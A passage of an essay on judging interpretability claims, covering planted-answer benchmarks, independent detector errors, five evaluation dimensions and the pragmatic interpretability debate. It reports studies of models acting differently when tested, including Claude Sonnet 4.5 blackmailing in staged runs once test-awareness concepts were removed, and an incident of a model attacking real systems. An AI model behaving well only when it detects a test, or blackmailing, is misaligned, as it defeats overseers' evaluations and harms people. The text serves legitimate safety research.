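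### Planted answers, second methods and simple baselines

Researchers can check a method on a network whose explanation they already know. InterpBench is a benchmark of partly synthetic transformers with planted algorithms that a method should recover. Audits of models with a hidden objective apply the same idea to a value-related trait. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights March 25* (2025) describes a follow-up to the audit by Marks and colleagues that compared eight techniques. Searching the training data and examining dictionary features worked best, though a keyword search helped only someone who knew what to search for.

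Success on a planted answer shows that a method can find that kind of structure, but ordinary values may be structured differently. The audited model had learned its objective from synthetic documents about it, so the cause was easier to trace than the causes of a trait built up from many faint influences. Štefánik and colleagues similarly object that the controlled settings of planted algorithms limit what researchers can learn from them about the most capable models.

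Agreement between two methods is stronger evidence the more independent their errors are. Suppose two detectors each wrongly report deception in 10% of honest transcripts. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong in 1% of those transcripts, but if both react to the word "secret" in the system prompt, they could be wrong in the same 10%. A lens and a verbaliser applied to the same activation may well share errors in this way, and so may two probes fitted to the same texts. The best confirmation comes from a different kind of evidence. For instance, when verbal descriptions suggested why Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered in Russian, the researchers found the faulty examples in its training data.

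A claim should also improve on what someone could learn without looking inside the model. Barez and colleagues complain that many papers omit this comparison and present carefully selected examples without reporting how often the method failed. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* advises researchers to start by prompting the model, reading its written reasoning and using simple probes, and to develop more elaborate methods only if these fail.

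Failing to beat a simple baseline is more damaging to some claims than to others. A commercial deception detector has failed if a careful reader of transcripts catches more lies. But a keyword filter that predicts a model's refusals as well as its internal representation of harm does not refute the claim that the model refuses because of that representation. Accurate prediction no longer supports the claim, though, so the evidence has to come from interventions, or from prompts that are harmful without containing the keywords or contain them without being harmful.

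### Evaluation awareness under five headings

Barez and colleagues propose judging claims along five dimensions, because a method can do well on one and badly on another:

| Dimension | What it asks | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do importance scores match the effects of interventions? | Correlation between scores and measured effects |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the identified parts account for? | Share of inputs where changing them has a meaningful effect |
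| Stability | Does the result survive changes that shouldn't matter? | Agreement across random seeds, settings and paraphrases |
| Causal validity | Are the parts necessary, sufficient and specific? | Effects of removing them, and effects on other behaviours |
| Human interpretability | Do the explanations help people? | Improvement in people's predictions of new outputs |

The claim that evaluation awareness restrains misconduct is a good test case because it has unusually direct evidence. When Gurnee and colleagues removed test-related concepts from Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a blackmail experiment, blackmail rose from 0 to 13 of 180 runs. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recounts an earlier audit of the same model, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. When the auditors subtracted a direction representing being tested,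 the rate rose to roughly 8%.

If the attribution is faithful, stronger awareness should predict a larger effect. If the representations of "fictional" and "benchmark" are strongly active in one scenario and weakly active in another, removing them should increase misconduct more in the first. The totals of 0 and 13 can't show whether this happens because they combine six versions of one scenario. Comparing the strength of these representations with the increase in misconduct across a few dozen different scenarios would test the prediction.

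The claim is weakest on completeness. The altered model still declined to blackmail anyone in 167 of 180 runs, so awareness of the test explains only a small part of its restraint in this scenario. The share could be larger if some awareness survived along directions that nobody removed. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit typically explains only 60% to 80% of the variation in a behaviour, but the share measured here is far lower.

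The evidence for stability is mixed. Two different interventions, one on a list of words and one on a single direction, increased misconduct, but both used the same model and staged scenarios. The figure of 13 in 180 is also compatible with a true rate between about 4% and 12%, and other scenarios could produce a rate outside that range. The Mythos 5 incident is evidence against stability, because the model repeatedly called the internet a simulation in its reasoning while it attacked real systems. A general claim about "evaluation awareness" covers both recognising a test of one's ethics, which may restrain a model, and treating a situation as a hacking exercise, which may make it less restrained.

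Causal validity has three parts. The survey measures necessity as the share of a behaviour that disappears when researchers remove the suspected cause:

necessity = 1 − (behaviour after removal / behaviour before)

If the behaviour is restraint, this gives 1 − (167/180)/(180/180), or about 0.07. Awareness was therefore necessary for the restraint in some runs, but not in most. The survey's test of sufficiency, which keeps only the suspected cause active, makes little sense here because a model with only its awareness of tests active wouldn't write anything. Researchers could instead strengthen the awareness in a realistic situation where a model does misbehave, and see whether the model stops misbehaving.

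Specificity is harder to establish. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes verifying that a change in behaviour comes from reduced awareness, and not from side effects of the intervention, as a core difficulty. The survey's measure of specificity divides the effect on the target behaviour by the sum of the effects on that behaviour and a set of others. If the removal changes the blackmail rate by 7 percentage points, the rate of coding errors by 1 and the refusal of harmless requests by 2, specificity is 7/10, or 0.7. A further check would use situations that the unaltered model doesn't recognise as tests. If removing the test-related concepts increases misconduct there as well, the removal must be doing something other than hiding the test.

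People find the explanation easy to understand, but that isn't enough to make it human-interpretable in the survey's sense. To test that, researchers would have to show people a set of new scenarios, tell half of the people about the role of evaluation awareness, and ask everyone to predict where the model will misbehave. If the informed group is right 75% of the time and the other group 60%, the explanation improves accuracy by 15 percentage points. Barez and colleagues warn that studies often show how understandable an explanation is but give less attention to whether it is faithful, which favors explanations that are merely persuasive.

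The evidence therefore supports the narrower claim that recognising a test was one cause of Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour in staged tests. This makes a score of 0% misalignment untrustworthy, but it isn't enough to predict how the model behaves when nobody is testing it. The survey can't specify exactly how high each score should be, and it acknowledges that any thresholds are somewhat arbitrary and that testing all five dimensions takes substantial resources.

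### What an explanation is for

How much evidence a claim needs also depends on what people want to use it for, and researchers disagree about that. The ambitious aim is to reverse-engineer a network almost completely. Its main attraction for safety is that someone who understood every part of a model could establish that something, such as deception, was absent. A negative result from a probe covers only the kind of deception the probe was trained to detect.

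Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had moved away from this aim over the previous year. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that ambitious work had made disappointing progress and that its methods work poorly on the behaviours that now matter, such as those of agents that reason at length and use tools. Sparse autoencoders still copied activations with substantial errors, and interventions were hard to interpret because networks tend to compensate for removed components. The team had spent the first half of 2024 trying to make the copies more accurate and simpler, but learned little about whether sparse autoencoders were useful until it tried them on practical tasks.

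Nanda's team now starts from a goal, such as preventing models from acting differently when tested, and chooses a task on current models that measures progress towards it. Its favourite example is the audit of Sonnet 4.5. Nanda writes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that ambitious reverse-engineering was useless for that problem, and that the difference in activations between a single pair of prompts worked. The team doesn't want ambitious research to stop, but regards it as one bet among several and thinks the next researcher to join the field would usually do more good elsewhere.

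The objections mostly concern what this way of working would miss. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the uses of their theories before developing them. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that interpretability has overhead that other methods avoid, yet must beat them on the same measures. Work then survives if it improves a score, whether or not it improves anyone's understanding. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* adds that understanding has had practical benefits. For example, the discovery of induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated patterns, led to better designs for a different type of language model.

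One reply to the commenter is that nearly all progress comes from incremental improvements, which can reduce risk substantially even if nobody solves the whole problem. Under the pragmatic approach, researchers can also explore freely for a limited period, ideally two weeks, after which the team asks them to find a task that would show whether they had learned something real. Two weeks seems very short for the kind of discovery the commenter has in mind.

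Anthropic's team announced a similar shift a year later. Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that the team had long worked towards fully understanding networks by breaking them into interpretable components, but now gives more weight to research likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its priorities are to detect misalignment that models don't put into words and to find the causes of unwanted behaviour. It still does basic research on how models think and generalise, at several levels of detail.

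Whether non-unique explanations are a problem depends on the researcher's aim. Méloux and colleagues note that someone who only wants to predict or control a network can accept several incompatible explanations if they all work. Classical mechanics, for example, has Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations, which use different underlying quantities but predict the same results. The same difference in aims also appears in the dispute over the subspace illusion, since defenders of the method could answer that its results were still useful for prediction and control.

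This tolerance has a limit in safety work because the situations that matter most are often untested. Two explanations of why a model refuses to help with weapons may fit every experiment so far equally well, yet predict different behaviour when the model has more autonomy. Partial understanding can justify the claim that a representation contributes to a behaviour, but ruling out a hidden objective requires something much closer to the ambitious aim, and no current method provides that.

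### Questions to ask of a claim

A reader who comes across the claim that some representation explains a model's value can ask:

- Which output did the researchers measure? A direction that changes answers to a questionnaire may have no effect on conduct.
- Did they choose the layer, direction and steering strength on the same data that they report?
- How does the method do on a network with random weights, or with randomly assigned labels?
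- What happens when they remove the representation, and how does that compare with removing something else of the same size?
- Which rival explanation would pass the same tests, and on what input would it predict something different?
- Has the explanation correctly predicted behaviour on a kind of input that played no part in finding it?
- Could someone have reached the same conclusion by reading the transcript or asking the model a different question?
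- In what share of cases does the explanation fail, and do the researchers say so?
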